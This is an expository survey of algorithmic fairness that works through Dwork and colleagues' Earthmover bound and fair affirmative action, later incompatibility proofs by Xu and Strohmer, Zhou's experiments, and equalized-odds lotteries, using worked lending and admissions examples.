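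They also use this idea to train classifiers whose approval rates stay close to a target when the population changes. In one test, they trained classifiers on income data from California and applied them to 11 other states. Their method's approval rates stayed closest to the target in all 11. On another standard income dataset, however, the method lost more accuracy than competing methods when they required low parity gaps.

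The framework describes both kinds of fairness in the same language. Individual fairness limits how much predictions change as people's features change, and group fairness limits how much they change as the mix of groups shifts. Taturyan and colleagues present this link as an analogy and do not prove that one limit implies the other, so the framework does not recover the Earthmover theorem.

Their result for individual fairness extends to whole groups. If we can turn $S$ into $T$ without moving anyone by more than $\rho$, the parity gap is at most $L\rho$. In the lending example with $L=1$, the smallest possible $\rho$ is 0.3, since some people must move up one credit band. This gives a bound of 0.3, while the Earthmover distance gives 0.12 because it averages over everyone, including the people who do not move.

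## Enforcing parity when the groups are far apart

If two groups are far apart under the metric, individual fairness permits a large parity gap, so a regulator who still wants parity has to require it separately. Dwork and colleagues propose a method for doing this that aims to compromise individual fairness as little as possible. They call it fair affirmative action, since parity between very different groups means preferential treatment for one of them. The method guarantees parity and preserves the Lipschitz condition within each group. Two people from different groups who are similar under the metric may still be treated very differently, although the method limits the average violation.

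### A population in two clusters

In their example, a minority $S$ makes up a tenth of the population and $T$ is everyone else. The metric follows credit scores and splits the population into two clusters. With 100 people, the numbers are:

| | Low credit | High credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| $T$ | 9 | 81 | 90 |

Dwork and colleagues say only that people are very close to others in their own cluster and very far from those in the other cluster. Let these distances be 0 and 1. Low-credit people make up 90% of $S$ but only 10% of $T$, so every coupling must pair at least 80% of $S$ with members of $T$ in the other cluster. The Earthmover distance is therefore 0.8.

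A lender has two loan advertisements, one with better terms. Under the Lipschitz condition, everyone with low credit has the same chance $p_0$ of seeing the better offer, and everyone with high credit has the same chance $p_1$. The parity gap is $0.8\,(p_1-p_0)$. If the lender shows the better offer to exactly the high-credit cluster, 90% of $T$ and 10% of $S$ see it, and this gap of 0.8 is the largest the theorem allows.

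If a regulator adds exact parity to the Lipschitz condition, then $p_0=p_1$, and everyone has the same chance of seeing the better offer. Tolerating a parity gap of 0.1 hardly helps, because the two chances can then differ by at most 0.125. Suppose the lender loses 1 for each low-credit person who sees the better offer and 1 for each high-credit person who sees the worse one. It loses nothing without a parity requirement, but under exact parity its smallest possible loss is 18, which it reaches by showing everyone the better offer.

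Without parity, the worse offer goes to 18 people, nine from each group. A lender hostile to $S$ can replace that offer with a message designed to drive customers away. The lender then loses 90% of $S$ but only 10% of $T$. The Lipschitz condition doesn't prevent this, because everyone in the low-credit cluster gets the same message.

### Sending one group through the other

Dwork and colleagues avoid both problems by first deciding how to treat the members of $T$, then giving each member of $S$ a mixture of the treatments that members of $T$ receive.

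**Step 1: match $S$ to $T$.** The data owner gives each person $x$ in $S$ a probability distribution $m_x$ over the members of $T$. Write $m_S$ for the average of these distributions and $U_T$ for the uniform distribution over $T$. The data owner chooses the $m_x$ by solving

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{m}\;&\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\sum_{y\in T}m_x(y)\,d(x,y)\\
\text{subject to}\;&D(m_x,m_{x'})\le d(x,x')\ \text{ for all } x,x'\in S\\
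&D_{tv}(m_S,U_T)\le\epsilon
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint requires similar members of $S$ to have similar distributions. Without it, and with $\epsilon=0$, this would be the ordinary Earthmover problem. The minimum value is a restricted Earthmover distance, which Dwork and colleagues write as $d_{EM+L}(S,T)$.

In the example with $\epsilon=0$, the nine low-credit members of $S$ must share one distribution. Each has a 1/9 chance of landing on a low-credit member of $T$ and an 8/9 chance of landing on a high-credit one. The one high-credit member of $S$ always lands on a high-credit member of $T$. The average distance moved is $0.9\times\tfrac{8}{9}=0.8$, the same as the Earthmover distance.

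The restricted distance can also be larger than the Earthmover distance. Suppose $S$ and $T$ each have two members, at positions 0 and 0.1 on a line. The groups are identical, so the Earthmover distance is 0. But sending each member of $S$ to their exact counterpart would violate the Lipschitz condition, because two people only 0.1 apart would get completely different distributions. The best allowed mapping sends each member to their counterpart with probability 0.55 and to the other person with probability 0.45, which makes the restricted distance 0.045. Groups this close get parity from the Lipschitz condition alone, so a data owner should save the method for groups that are far apart.

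**Step 2: adjust the loss.** Each member of $T$ now stands in for some fraction of the members of $S$, so the data owner adds their losses:

$$L'(y,a)=L(y,a)+\sum_{x\in S}m_x(y)\,L(x,a)$$

Summed over $T$, the adjusted loss equals the lender's total loss on both groups.

In step 3, the data owner finds the classifier for $T$ alone that minimises the adjusted loss under the Lipschitz condition. In the example, this classifier shows the better offer to all 81 high-credit members of $T$ and to none of the nine with low credit.

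**Step 4: combine the two.** A member of $S$ draws a member of $T$ from $m_x$ and receives that person's treatment, so

$$\mu_x(a)=\sum_{y\in T}m_x(y)\,\mu_y(a)$$

The last column of this table shows the result for the lender with the losses above:

| | Lipschitz condition only | Lipschitz condition and parity | Fair affirmative action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of better offer, low credit in $S$ | 0 | 1 | 8/9 |
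| Chance of better offer, low credit in $T$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of better offer, high credit in either group | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rate in $S$ | 10% | 100% | 90% |
| Rate in $T$ | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Lender's total loss | 0 | 18 | 8 |

The lender loses less than half as much as it would under parity with the full Lipschitz condition. The hostile message also can no longer be used to target $S$, because it now reaches 10% of each group.

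The paper's list of steps uses the adjusted loss $L'$, but its formal definition of the combined classifier refers to the original fairness program, restricted to $T$. The guarantees hold either way, since their proofs don't depend on the loss, but the resulting classifier can change. Suppose each better offer to a low-credit person adds 11 to the lender's loss instead of 1. With the original loss, the classifier stays as in the table and the lender's total loss is 88. With the adjusted loss, the lender does better by withdrawing the better offer from everyone, for a total loss of 82. This still satisfies parity but benefits no applicant.

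Dwork and colleagues treat the adjustment as optional. A lender might ask to omit it because the lender knows too little about $S$. They also mention a hypothetical legal status, based on past discrimination, under which the lender would have no control over the outcomes for $S$.

### Which guarantees survive

Proposition 4.1 of the paper guarantees that the combined classifier has parity between $S$ and $T$ up to $\epsilon$ and satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every pair within $S$ and every pair within $T$.

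Parity holds up to $\epsilon$ because both groups get their outcomes from the same classifier on $T$. Members of $T$ are classified directly, while members of $S$ are first mapped to $T$, with an overall distribution $m_S$ that is within $\epsilon$ of uniform. Applying the same classifier to two distributions cannot move them further apart. Likewise, two members $x$ and $x'$ of $S$ are mapped to distributions over $T$ that differ by at most $d(x,x')$, so their outcome distributions also differ by at most $d(x,x')$. Within $T$, Step 3 imposes the Lipschitz condition directly.

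The method gives up the Lipschitz condition between the groups. In the example, a low-credit member of $S$ has an 8/9 chance of the better offer, while a low-credit member of $T$ at distance 0 has none. Proposition 4.2 bounds the average size of these violations for total variation distance:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max_{y\in T}\,\bigl[D_{tv}(\mu_x,\mu_y)-d(x,y)\bigr]\le d_{EM+L}(S,T)$$

For each member of $S$, the left-hand side takes the worst comparison with anyone in $T$, and then averages over $S$. To prove the bound, fix $x$ in $S$ and $y$ in $T$, and let $z$ be the member of $T$ whom $x$ draws:

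$$\begin{aligned}
D_{tv}(\mu_x,\mu_y)&\le\sum_{z\in T}m_x(z)\,D_{tv}(\mu_z,\mu_y)\\
&\le\sum_{z\in T}m_x(z)\,d(z,y)\\
&\le d(x,y)+\sum_{z\in T}m_x(z)\,d(x,z)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the treatment of $x$ is a mixture of the treatments of the people $x$ might draw. The second follows from the Lipschitz condition within $T$, and the third follows from the triangle inequality. The last sum is the average distance that $x$ travels in Step 1, and averaging it over $S$ gives $d_{EM+L}(S,T)$.

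The proof gives a stronger result than the proposition, because it bounds each person's violation by the distance that person travels. The high-credit member of $S$ travels no distance, so the Lipschitz condition still holds in full between that member and everyone in $T$. The nine low-credit members each travel 8/9 on average, and their worst violation is also 8/9. The worst violation averages 0.8 over $S$, so the bound is exact in this example.

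An average violation of 0.8 is a weak guarantee, since no violation can exceed 1. A regulator can lower the average by tolerating some disparity. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the restricted distance falls to 0.7, the low-credit members of $S$ see the better offer with probability 7/9, and 80% of $S$ sees it compared with 90% of $T$. In this population, the parity gap and the average violation always add up to 0.8, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount.

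Dwork and colleagues describe this as minimizing both the lender's loss and the disruption of fairness between the groups, while requiring parity and fairness within each group. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) similarly starts with achieving parity, then adds individual fairness as a constraint so that the adjustments for parity do not unduly harm individuals.

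### Dropping the condition between groups

A simpler method would require parity and keep the Lipschitz condition only within each group. Wu and colleagues describe fair affirmative action roughly this way, leaving out the matching step. For the lender in the table, both methods give the same classifier, with a loss of 8.

This matters when a lender wants $S$ to fail. The lender can show the better offer to the nine low-credit members of $S$ and deny it to the one with high credit. In $T$, it shows the offer only to the 81 people with high credit. Both groups receive the offer at a rate of 90%, so parity is exact. The Lipschitz condition holds within each group, because people in the same cluster and group get the same treatment and the clusters are at distance 1. The lender has set up the self-fulfilling prophecy, and the simpler method allows it because it doesn't require the high-credit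 member of $S$ to be treated similarly to the high-credit members of $T$.

Fair affirmative action restores that link through the matching. The high-credit member of $S$ always draws a high-credit member of $T$, so the lender cannot deny this person the better offer without denying it to 81 people whose business it wants.

Dwork and colleagues also argue for relaxing the condition between groups because distances across groups may be less reliable than distances within them. This argument only partly supports their method, because Step 1 uses the distances across groups to choose the matching. If those distances are wrong, parity and fairness within each group still hold, but members of $S$ may be matched to the wrong people in $T$ and receive their treatment.

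Kim and colleagues later turned the matching into a test for any classifier with parity. They prove that if two groups have the same distribution of predictions, people can be matched across the groups so that partners get equal predictions. They use the average squared distance between partners' features to judge whether the classifier reaches parity in a reasonable way. If the credit metric replaces the squared distance, the average for the hostile lender's matching is 1, because every pair joins a low-credit and a high-credit person. If the lender instead approved the high-credit member of $S$ and eight of the other nine, the average would be 0.8.

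Models trained with a matching chosen in advance predict less accurately when people are matched by features alone than when the matching also penalises pairs with different true outcomes, such as someone who repaid a loan and someone who defaulted. In experiments, the method produced better individual fairness than standard ways of enforcing parity.

### Changing the metric

Dwork and colleagues' other alternative keeps the Lipschitz condition for all pairs but changes the metric. The data owner looks for a metric as close as possible to the old one that makes the Earthmover distance between $S$ and $T$ small. Parity then follows from the theorem. Dwork and colleagues suggest changing mainly the distances between the groups, so that the strongest members of $S$ are close to the strongest members of $T$. This assumes that the original metric misses potential that went undeveloped because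 of unequal access to resources.

They point out that some college admissions offices do something similar when they add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 400 to 600 in $S$ and from 500 to 700 in $T$, and the distance between two applicants is their difference in score divided by 1,000. The groups are 0.1 apart. Adding 100 points to every score in $S$ reduces this to 0 without changing any distance within a group. Every classifier that is individually fair under the new metric then has exact parity. Unlike fair affirmative action, this also limits how differently any two applicants from different groups can be treated, but the limit is set by the new distances. An applicant from $S$ with an original score of 550 is now at distance 0 from a member of $T$ with 650, and at distance 0.1 from one with 550.

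This works because the two groups' scores have the same shape, so a shift can line them up. No shift can do that in the two-cluster example. If the new metric keeps the distances within each group and puts the high-credit member of $S$ at distance 0 from those in $T$, the triangle inequality keeps the nine low-credit members of $S$ at least 1 away from the high-credit members of $T$. The Earthmover distance is then still at least 0.8. To reduce it, the data owner has to shrink distances within the groups as well, which forces the lender to treat people with low and high credit more alike and, if the distances shrink far enough, to give everyone the same chance again.

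*Matching Code and Law* (2017) proposes moving the data instead of changing the metric. It transports each person's observable data to a corrected version, which the decision-maker then uses. People who are similar in the original data should stay similar in the corrected data, and the corrected data should give no information about group membership. The distances between corrected records can serve as an adjusted metric.

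### Protected groups that overlap

Dwork and colleagues leave open how to give preferential treatment to several protected groups that overlap, such as women and members of an ethnic minority. If the groups are disjoint, the data owner can match each one separately to the people in no protected group, and any two protected groups then have parity with each other up to $2\epsilon$.

Someone who belongs to two groups has only one distribution over $T$, and it must count towards parity for both. A single linear program can handle this with one parity constraint for each group. The program always has a solution, because giving everyone the uniform distribution over $T$ satisfies every constraint. The proofs of both propositions still work if $T$ contains the people who belong to none of the groups. The method fails only if the protected groups cover the whole population, because then there is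 nobody to match them to.

The harder problem is that parity for each of two groups guarantees little for people who belong to both. In the earlier example, where the women in $S$ are all weak applicants and the women in $T$ are all strong ones, the lender approves 45% of $S$ and of $T$ and, if the two are equally large, 45% of women and of men. Yet it approves only 20% of the women in $S$. *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) identifies this as a general weakness of group criteria, because a classifier can satisfy a criterion for race and for gender separately but fail it for the two combined.

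One remedy is to treat every combination of sensitive attribute values as its own group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) does this by merging all the sensitive attributes into one, which turns the open problem into the easier case of groups that don't overlap. Parity across these smaller groups implies parity across the larger ones, because the approval rate for women, for example, is an average of the rates for minority and majority women. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) notes that parity across the larger groups does not guarantee parity across the smaller ones.

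Ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 combinations. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proves for its own ratio-based criterion that protecting these combinations also protects every group defined by fewer attributes. By its formula, there are 59,048 groups in total, including the full combinations. With realistic categories, such as seven for race and twenty for country of origin, Wu and colleagues count more than a thousand combinations. They warn that so many constraints could make the best classifier much worse, and that it is difficult to collect a large enough sample for each combination. Fair affirmative action would also need reliable distances between each small group and $T$.

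Related selection problems have partial solutions. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that randomises the order of search results or job candidates. Every ranking meets limits on how many members of each group appear in each block of positions, and each individual has a guaranteed minimum chance of appearing in a given block. The algorithm requires any two groups to be disjoint or nested, so it cannot handle groups that partly overlap, such as women and an ethnic minority.

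*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) does allow overlapping groups. A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly chosen volunteers who debate a policy question, and its organisers set quotas for features such as gender, age and education. The paper's algorithm meets all the quotas and makes the volunteers' chances of selection as equal as possible by maximising the lowest chance. For one panel, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so the average chance was 6.4%. An older algorithm gave some volunteers a chance of at most 0.03%, whereas the new one gave everyone at least 2.6%. By June 2021, one organisation had used the new algorithm to select more than 40 panels.

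As in fair affirmative action, the algorithm treats the group requirement as fixed and comes as close to individual fairness as that requirement permits. But it uses no similarity metric, since every volunteer deserves the same chance. It also does not determine which volunteers serve together. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) points out that many lotteries over panels give individuals the same chances, and proposes using the most random one. Quotas for single features still don't protect combinations of features. A panel can have the right number of women and the right number of graduates but no women with degrees.

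## Later proofs and measurements of conflict between the two

Fair affirmative action reaches parity by giving up the Lipschitz condition between groups. In *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, Xu and Strohmer proved that a predictor usually cannot keep that condition if it must have parity and also be as accurate as parity allows. Other researchers have found a similar conflict in data, but their experiments measure similarity by the distance between features or scores, so they don't test the Earthmover theorem. The theorem needs a metric for what people deserve in the task at hand.

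### The cheapest route to parity

Xu and Strohmer start with a model's numerical prediction for each person, such as a score between 0 and 1. They then adjust the predictions to have the same distribution in every group. This is a strong form of statistical parity, because any cutoff would approve all groups at the same rate. They look for the adjustment that achieves this with the smallest average squared change to the predictions.

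For a single score, the best adjustment matches people by rank. The person at the 30th percentile of $S$ and the person at the 30th percentile of $T$ get the same new score, which is the average of their old scores if the groups are equally large. Suppose the scores in $S$ run evenly from 0.2 to 0.6 and those in $T$ from 0.4 to 0.8. Everyone in $S$ scores 0.2 below their counterpart in $T$, so the adjustment adds 0.1 to each score in $S$ and subtracts 0.1 from each in $T$. The scores in both groups then run from 0.3 to 0.7.

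A lender can also make only part of the adjustment. Adding and subtracting 0.05, half the full amount, leaves a difference of 0.1 between the groups' average scores. Each partial adjustment is the smallest change to the predictions that reduces the disparity to that level. Together, these adjustments form a Pareto frontier, along which the lender can reduce disparity only by giving up accuracy.

### Why the adjustment breaks the Lipschitz condition

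Write $f(x,g)$ for the final prediction for a person with features $x$ in group $g$. Xu and Strohmer use two definitions of individual fairness. The first is the Lipschitz condition with a constant $K$ multiplying the distance, applied to any two people, whatever their groups. The weaker definition has two thresholds, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$:

$$d(x,x')<\epsilon\;\Rightarrow\;|f(x,g)-f(x',g')|<\delta$$

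In both definitions, the distance ignores group membership, so two people with the same features are at distance 0 even if one is in $S$ and the other in $T$. The Lipschitz condition requires the same prediction for both, while the weaker definition lets their predictions differ by any amount below $\delta$.

The adjustment step uses the original score as its only feature, so a member of $S$ and a member of $T$ who both scored 0.5 are at distance 0. The Lipschitz condition therefore requires them to receive the same adjusted score for any constant $K$, but the adjustment gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Half the adjustment gives them 0.55 and 0.45, which also violates the condition. Theorem 3.1 of the paper shows in general that neither the full adjustment nor any partial one satisfies the Lipschitz condition for any $K$. Theorem 3.4 extends the result to the original model and the adjustment taken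 together.

The theorems assume that the original predictions do not already have parity, that they vary continuously, and that the adjustment supplies a prediction for every possible score in every group. The second assumption excludes a lender with only three credit bands, because the best adjustment might have to assign different predictions at random within a band.

This last assumption must be read strictly. Suppose the groups are equally large, the scores in $S$ run evenly from 0 to 0.3, and those in $T$ run evenly from 0.7 to 1. The best adjustment adds 0.35 in $S$ and subtracts 0.35 in $T$, so both groups run from 0.35 to 0.65. A member of $S$ and a member of $T$ start at least 0.4 apart and end at most 0.3 apart, so the Lipschitz condition holds for everyone with $K=1$. A lender could apply one formula to both groups by joining the two adjustments with a straight line between 0.3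 and 0.7, where nobody scores. The theorem's conclusion therefore requires the groups' actual scores to overlap, and it is guaranteed if they cover the same range. A formula that assigns a value to every possible score is not enough.

Adding noise that averages zero to the best adjustment still leaves the two people who scored 0.5 with different expected predictions. If the noise has the same distribution for both, their distributions of outcomes still differ. Xu and Strohmer acknowledge that enough noise would make the two kinds of fairness compatible, but only by making the decision so random that qualifications hardly matter.

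### What the weaker definition allows

The best adjustment does satisfy the weaker definition if $\delta$ is large enough. Let $L$ be the largest change that the adjustment makes to anyone's score. Two people whose scores were less than $\epsilon$ apart can each move by at most $L$, so they end up less than $\epsilon+2L$ apart. The adjustment is therefore fair in the weaker sense whenever

$$L\le\frac{\delta-\epsilon}{2}$$

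In the example with overlapping groups, $L$ is 0.1, so $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.25$ are enough for the full adjustment. If a regulator allows only $\delta=0.15$, the lender can still make a guaranteed fraction $(\delta-\epsilon)/2L$ of the adjustment, here one half, which leaves a difference of 0.1 between the average scores. Xu and Strohmer use two groups with bell-shaped distributions that differ only in their means to show that the condition on $L$ cannot be loosened in general.

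This compatibility requires giving up the Earthmover bound. If $S$ and $T$ have identical scores, the distance between them is 0, and the Lipschitz condition allows no difference between the groups. A lender who adds 0.2 to every score in $T$ still satisfies the weaker definition with $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.25$.

### Why the Earthmover theorem still holds

Dwork and colleagues bounded the gap in outcomes between groups for every individually fair classifier. Xu and Strohmer prove theorems only about the most accurate predictor at each level of disparity. They exclude constant predictors, which satisfy both kinds of fairness but are useless.

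The two results can apply to the same groups. Suppose the scores run evenly from 0.20 to 0.60 in $S$ and from 0.21 to 0.61 in $T$, and the difference in score is the right metric. The Earthmover distance is 0.01, and the groups' average scores also differ by 0.01, the theorem's upper bound. The lender therefore has approximate parity without adjusting any scores. To remove the remaining difference with the smallest changes, the lender would add 0.005 to each score in $S$ and subtract 0.005 from each score in $T$. Two people who had the same score, one from each group, would then be 0.01 apart, which violates the Lipschitz condition. The conflict that Xu and Strohmer found can therefore arise between nearly identical groups if the lender requires exact parity.

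Later accounts have overstated their result. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026), a review of 16 works that address both kinds of fairness, cites Xu and Strohmer for the claim that the two are incompatible "except in trivial cases". The theorems support this only if accuracy is also required. For example, the groups that run from 0.2 to 0.6 and from 0.4 to 0.8 are mirror images around 0.5, so replacing each score $y$ with $|y-0.5|$ gives both exactly the same distribution. The formula also satisfies the Lipschitz condition with $K=1$ and is neither constant nor random, so a lender would reject it only because it is inaccurate.

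The review also gets the direction of the Earthmover theorem wrong. Citing Dwork and colleagues among others, it suggests that individual fairness can imply group fairness when groups occupy "well-separated regions of the feature space", but the theorem gives the strongest guarantee when the groups are close together.

### Zhou's experiments on real and simulated data

In *Group vs. Individual Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Zhou found a trade-off between parity and individual fairness on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In a separate experiment on simulated data, Zhou found that enforcing parity reduces individual fairness more when groups are further apart. Wu and colleagues cite the Adult experiment, rather than the simulation, as evidence for this second result.

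Both experiments used a disparate-impact remover, which changes people's numerical features to bring the two groups' distributions closer together. A repair level from 0 to 1 controls how far the distributions move. Zhou measured group fairness by the parity gap and individual fairness by consistency, which is one minus the nearest-neighbour measure that Wu and colleagues describe. A consistency of 1 means everyone gets the same decision as their neighbours. Zhou identified neighbours by the plain distance between their non-sensitive features.

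For Adult, Zhou trained logistic regression models on age, education, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses. The models never used sex or race directly. When sex defined the groups, consistency fell gradually as the repair level rose to about 0.6, where the parity gap reached zero. When race defined the groups, parity also improved as consistency fell, though less smoothly.

To study the distance between groups, Zhou simulated populations of 20,000 people, with 8,000 in an advantaged group and 12,000 in a disadvantaged one. The favourable outcome occurred in 55% of the first group and 40% of the second. Each person had five features, and Zhou varied one at a time, changing the difference between the groups' means or between their variances. Zhou created 30 populations for each of the four cases and measured the distance between the groups with the sliced Wasserstein distance,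 which combines the distances between many one-dimensional projections of the data and is faster to compute than the full Wasserstein distance.

The parity gap shrank in all four cases, but consistency did not always suffer. These are the approximate results at a distance of 0.2, along with the distance at which consistency started to fall:

| What differs between the groups | Consistency before repair | Consistency after repair | Consistency falls from |
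|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a bell-shaped feature | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.125 |
| Variance of a bell-shaped feature | 0.953 | 0.963 | no fall up to 0.225 |
| Mean of a gamma-distributed feature | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Variance of a gamma-distributed feature | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.24 |

Zhou then varied both features together in 1,000 populations for each kind of difference. When the means differed, consistency began to fall at a distance between 0.225 and 0.265. When only the variances differed, consistency always rose.

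This is probably because repair moves people differently in the two cases. If the means differ, repair pushes everyone in one group up and everyone in the other down, so it separates people with the same features across the whole range. If only the variances differ, repair hardly moves people near the average, where most people are.

The distances in the table are not general thresholds. In Adult, the trade-off appeared even though the groups defined by race were only 0.106 apart by Zhou's measure, less than any distance in the last column. The groups defined by sex were 0.224 apart.

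Zhou also tested reweighing, a method that leaves people's features unchanged and changes how much each training example counts. It gives more weight to favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group and less to those in the advantaged one. With the outcome rates in the simulation, these weights are about 1.15 and 0.84. Moving all the weights closer to 1 weakens the method's effect.

In 1,000 simulated populations, Zhou weakened the parity method in steps of a tenth. The first step down from full strength increased the parity gap in 972 populations and improved consistency, the measure of individual fairness, in 942. The last step, which switched the method off, increased the gap in 971 but improved consistency in only 486. So when the method was strengthened from off to full in these simulations, the first step reduced individual fairness about as often as it improved it, and the last step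 almost always reduced it.

The experiments show that common methods of enforcing parity often make decisions less consistent among people with similar data, especially when one group's average is well below the other's. But none of them measures the gap that the Earthmover theorem limits. Zhou's models apply fixed cutoffs, which the Lipschitz condition generally rules out, and people who are nearest neighbours by age and working hours may not deserve similar treatment.

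### Law students and communities

Xu and Strohmer applied their weaker definition to two datasets from the review's list. The first covers 20,454 law students, grouped as white and non-white, and the task is to predict their grades. In the second, the "individuals" are 1,994 US communities, grouped by whether their African American share is above or below 30%, and the task is to predict crimes per 100,000 people.

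With linear regression, the estimated bound on the largest adjustment, $L$, was 0.959 for the students and 1.045 for the communities. Full parity for the students is therefore guaranteed to be compatible with the weaker definition only if $\delta$ exceeds $\epsilon$ by at least 1.918. If the regulator allows 60% of that difference, compatibility is guaranteed up to 60% of the way to parity. A neural network required larger adjustments, with a bound of 1.385 for the communities.

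These percentages follow from the formula for the guarantee. Xu and Strohmer did not count how many similar students received different predictions. Because $L$ is an upper bound on the largest change, most students' predictions may have changed far less. The adjustment step measures similarity by the difference between the model's own predictions, so if those predictions are biased, two equally able students can be far apart before the adjustment begins.

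### Lotteries with sudden jumps

Like statistical parity, equalized odds can conflict with individual fairness. It requires groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, which a lender often cannot achieve with one cutoff per group. As a group's cutoff moves, its two rates trace out a curve, and different groups' curves may never meet at a useful point. In 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed giving each group two cutoffs. The lender rejects everyone below the lower one, approves everyone above the upper one and decides by lottery for those in between.

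*Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) describes a version for models that output only yes or no. An algorithm calculates a probability of reversal for each of the four combinations of group and prediction, then reverses predictions at random with those probabilities. Suppose that in one group the lender reverses 10% of approvals and 20% of denials. People just above the model's original cutoff then have a 0.9 chance of approval, and people just below it have a 0.2 chance. Random reversal reduces the gap between them from 1 to 0.7 but does not remove it.

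Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, examined the two-cutoff method on US credit scores from 2003. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance of a loan, while one with a score of 25 had a 50% chance, though the first was only about 3% more likely to default. An applicant with a score of 49.5 also had a 50% chance, although the applicant at 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. The Lipschitz condition forbids only the jump at 25. It always permits treating two people equally, so giving applicants at 25 and 49.5 the same chance is a problem of accuracy.

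Small and colleagues also object that Black applicants between their two cutoffs had a 97.2% chance of approval, which no white applicant could get at any score, just as no Black applicant could get a 50% chance. They propose a requirement called equalised individual odds, under which every chance of approval available in one group must be available at some score in every other group.

Their remedy replaces the flat lottery with a curve that rises continuously from 0 at the lower cutoff to 1 at the upper one. Let $t_0$ and $t_1$ be the cutoffs and $p$ the lottery's chance of approval. The curve passes through $p$ at the score

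$$\tau=t_0+(1-p)(t_1-t_0)$$

This keeps the average chance across the interval at $p$. The simplest curve consists of two straight lines that meet at $\tau$, and its steepest slope is the larger of

$$\frac{p}{(1-p)(t_1-t_0)}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1-p}{p\,(t_1-t_0)}$$

If the cutoffs are 25 points apart and $p=0.5$, each point adds 0.04 to the chance of approval. With $p=0.8$, the curve reaches 0.8 within the first five points, so each of those points adds 0.16. Smoother curves use polynomials of degree four or lower. Applicants are not spread evenly over the scores, so Small and colleagues choose the cutoffs and $p$ again for each type of curve to restore equalized odds.

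They tested four curves on the credit data and on scores from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. For each group, the table gives the largest change in the chance of a positive classification per point of score, from the gentlest of the four curves to the steepest:

| Data and group | Largest change per point |
|---|---|
| Credit, white | 0.027 to 0.091 |
| Credit, Black | 0.092 to 0.416 |
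| Credit, Asian | 0.064 to 0.265 |
| Credit, Hispanic | single cutoff at 30 |
| COMPAS, Caucasian men | 0.075 to 0.254 |
| COMPAS, Caucasian women | 0.073 to 0.513 |
| COMPAS, African American women | 0.072 to 0.427 |
| COMPAS, African American men | single cutoff at 48 |

The curves changed accuracy by at most 0.025 percentage points in any group compared with the flat lottery, and they still satisfied equalized odds almost exactly. On the credit data, the disparity in error rates was 0.28 when each group had the cutoff that maximised its accuracy, and below 0.00014 with any of the curves. On COMPAS, it fell from 0.148 to below 0.00025.

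This is good evidence that the jumps in the flat lottery are unnecessary for most groups. But a finite slope can still be steep. On the steepest curve, one point of credit score can change a Black applicant's chance by about 42 percentage points.

The remedy also leaves a single cutoff for the group whose scores predict outcomes least well, because the other groups' error rates must match its own. A Hispanic applicant with a score of 29.5 is certain to be denied, and one with a score of 30 is certain to be approved. This violates the Lipschitz condition for any small constant. It also fails the paper's own test of equalised individual odds, because every Hispanic applicant's chance of approval is either 0 or 1.

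Small and colleagues measure similarity by the difference in score, and only within a group. They assume that two people from different groups are never similar enough to compare. A white and a Black applicant with the same score can therefore have very different chances without this counting as a violation. Unlike fair affirmative action, the curves put no limit on the average violation between groups.

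## How the choice of similarity metric decides the result

The Earthmover theorem holds for any metric with distances of at most 1, so it does not establish which metric is right. But the metric determines how far apart two groups are, and so how large a gap in outcomes individual fairness permits between them. For the same applicants, individual fairness can permit a large gap under one plausible metric and require exact parity under another.

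### One population under two metrics

Suppose five people from $S$ and five from $T$ apply to a college and take a test marked out of 100:

| Rank in own group | Score in $S$ | Score in $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 45 | 65 |
| 3 | 50 | 70 |
| 4 | 60 | 80 |
| 5 (highest) | 80 | 90 |

Under a raw-score metric, the distance between two applicants is the difference between their scores divided by 100. Pairing applicants of equal rank gives the Earthmover distance:

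$$\frac{0.10+0.20+0.20+0.20+0.10}{5}=0.16$$

The worst-case bias is therefore 0.16. It occurs if the college admits each applicant with probability $(\text{score}-40)/100$, which gives average admission rates of 15% in $S$ and 31% in $T$.

Under a rank metric, the distance between two applicants is the difference between their ranks in their own groups, divided by 4. Everyone in $S$ is now at distance 0 from the person of the same rank in $T$, so the Earthmover distance between the groups is 0 and every individually fair classifier has exact parity. For example, the college could admit applicants with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, from the lowest rank to the highest, which gives both groups an admission rate of 50%.

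This classifier treats people with the same score differently. An applicant with 50 points has a 0.5 chance in $S$, where that score is in the middle, and no chance in $T$, where it is the lowest. The rank metric allows this because it places these two applicants 0.5 apart. Under the raw-score metric, the distance between them is 0, so they must have the same chance.

A classifier can satisfy both metrics only if it hardly distinguishes between applicants. The two people with 50 points must have equal chances, which means that everyone at ranks 1 and 3 must too. The two people with 80 points impose the same constraint on ranks 4 and 5. Since the members of $S$ with 50 and 60 points are only 0.10 apart, no two of the ten applicants can have chances that differ by more than 0.10.

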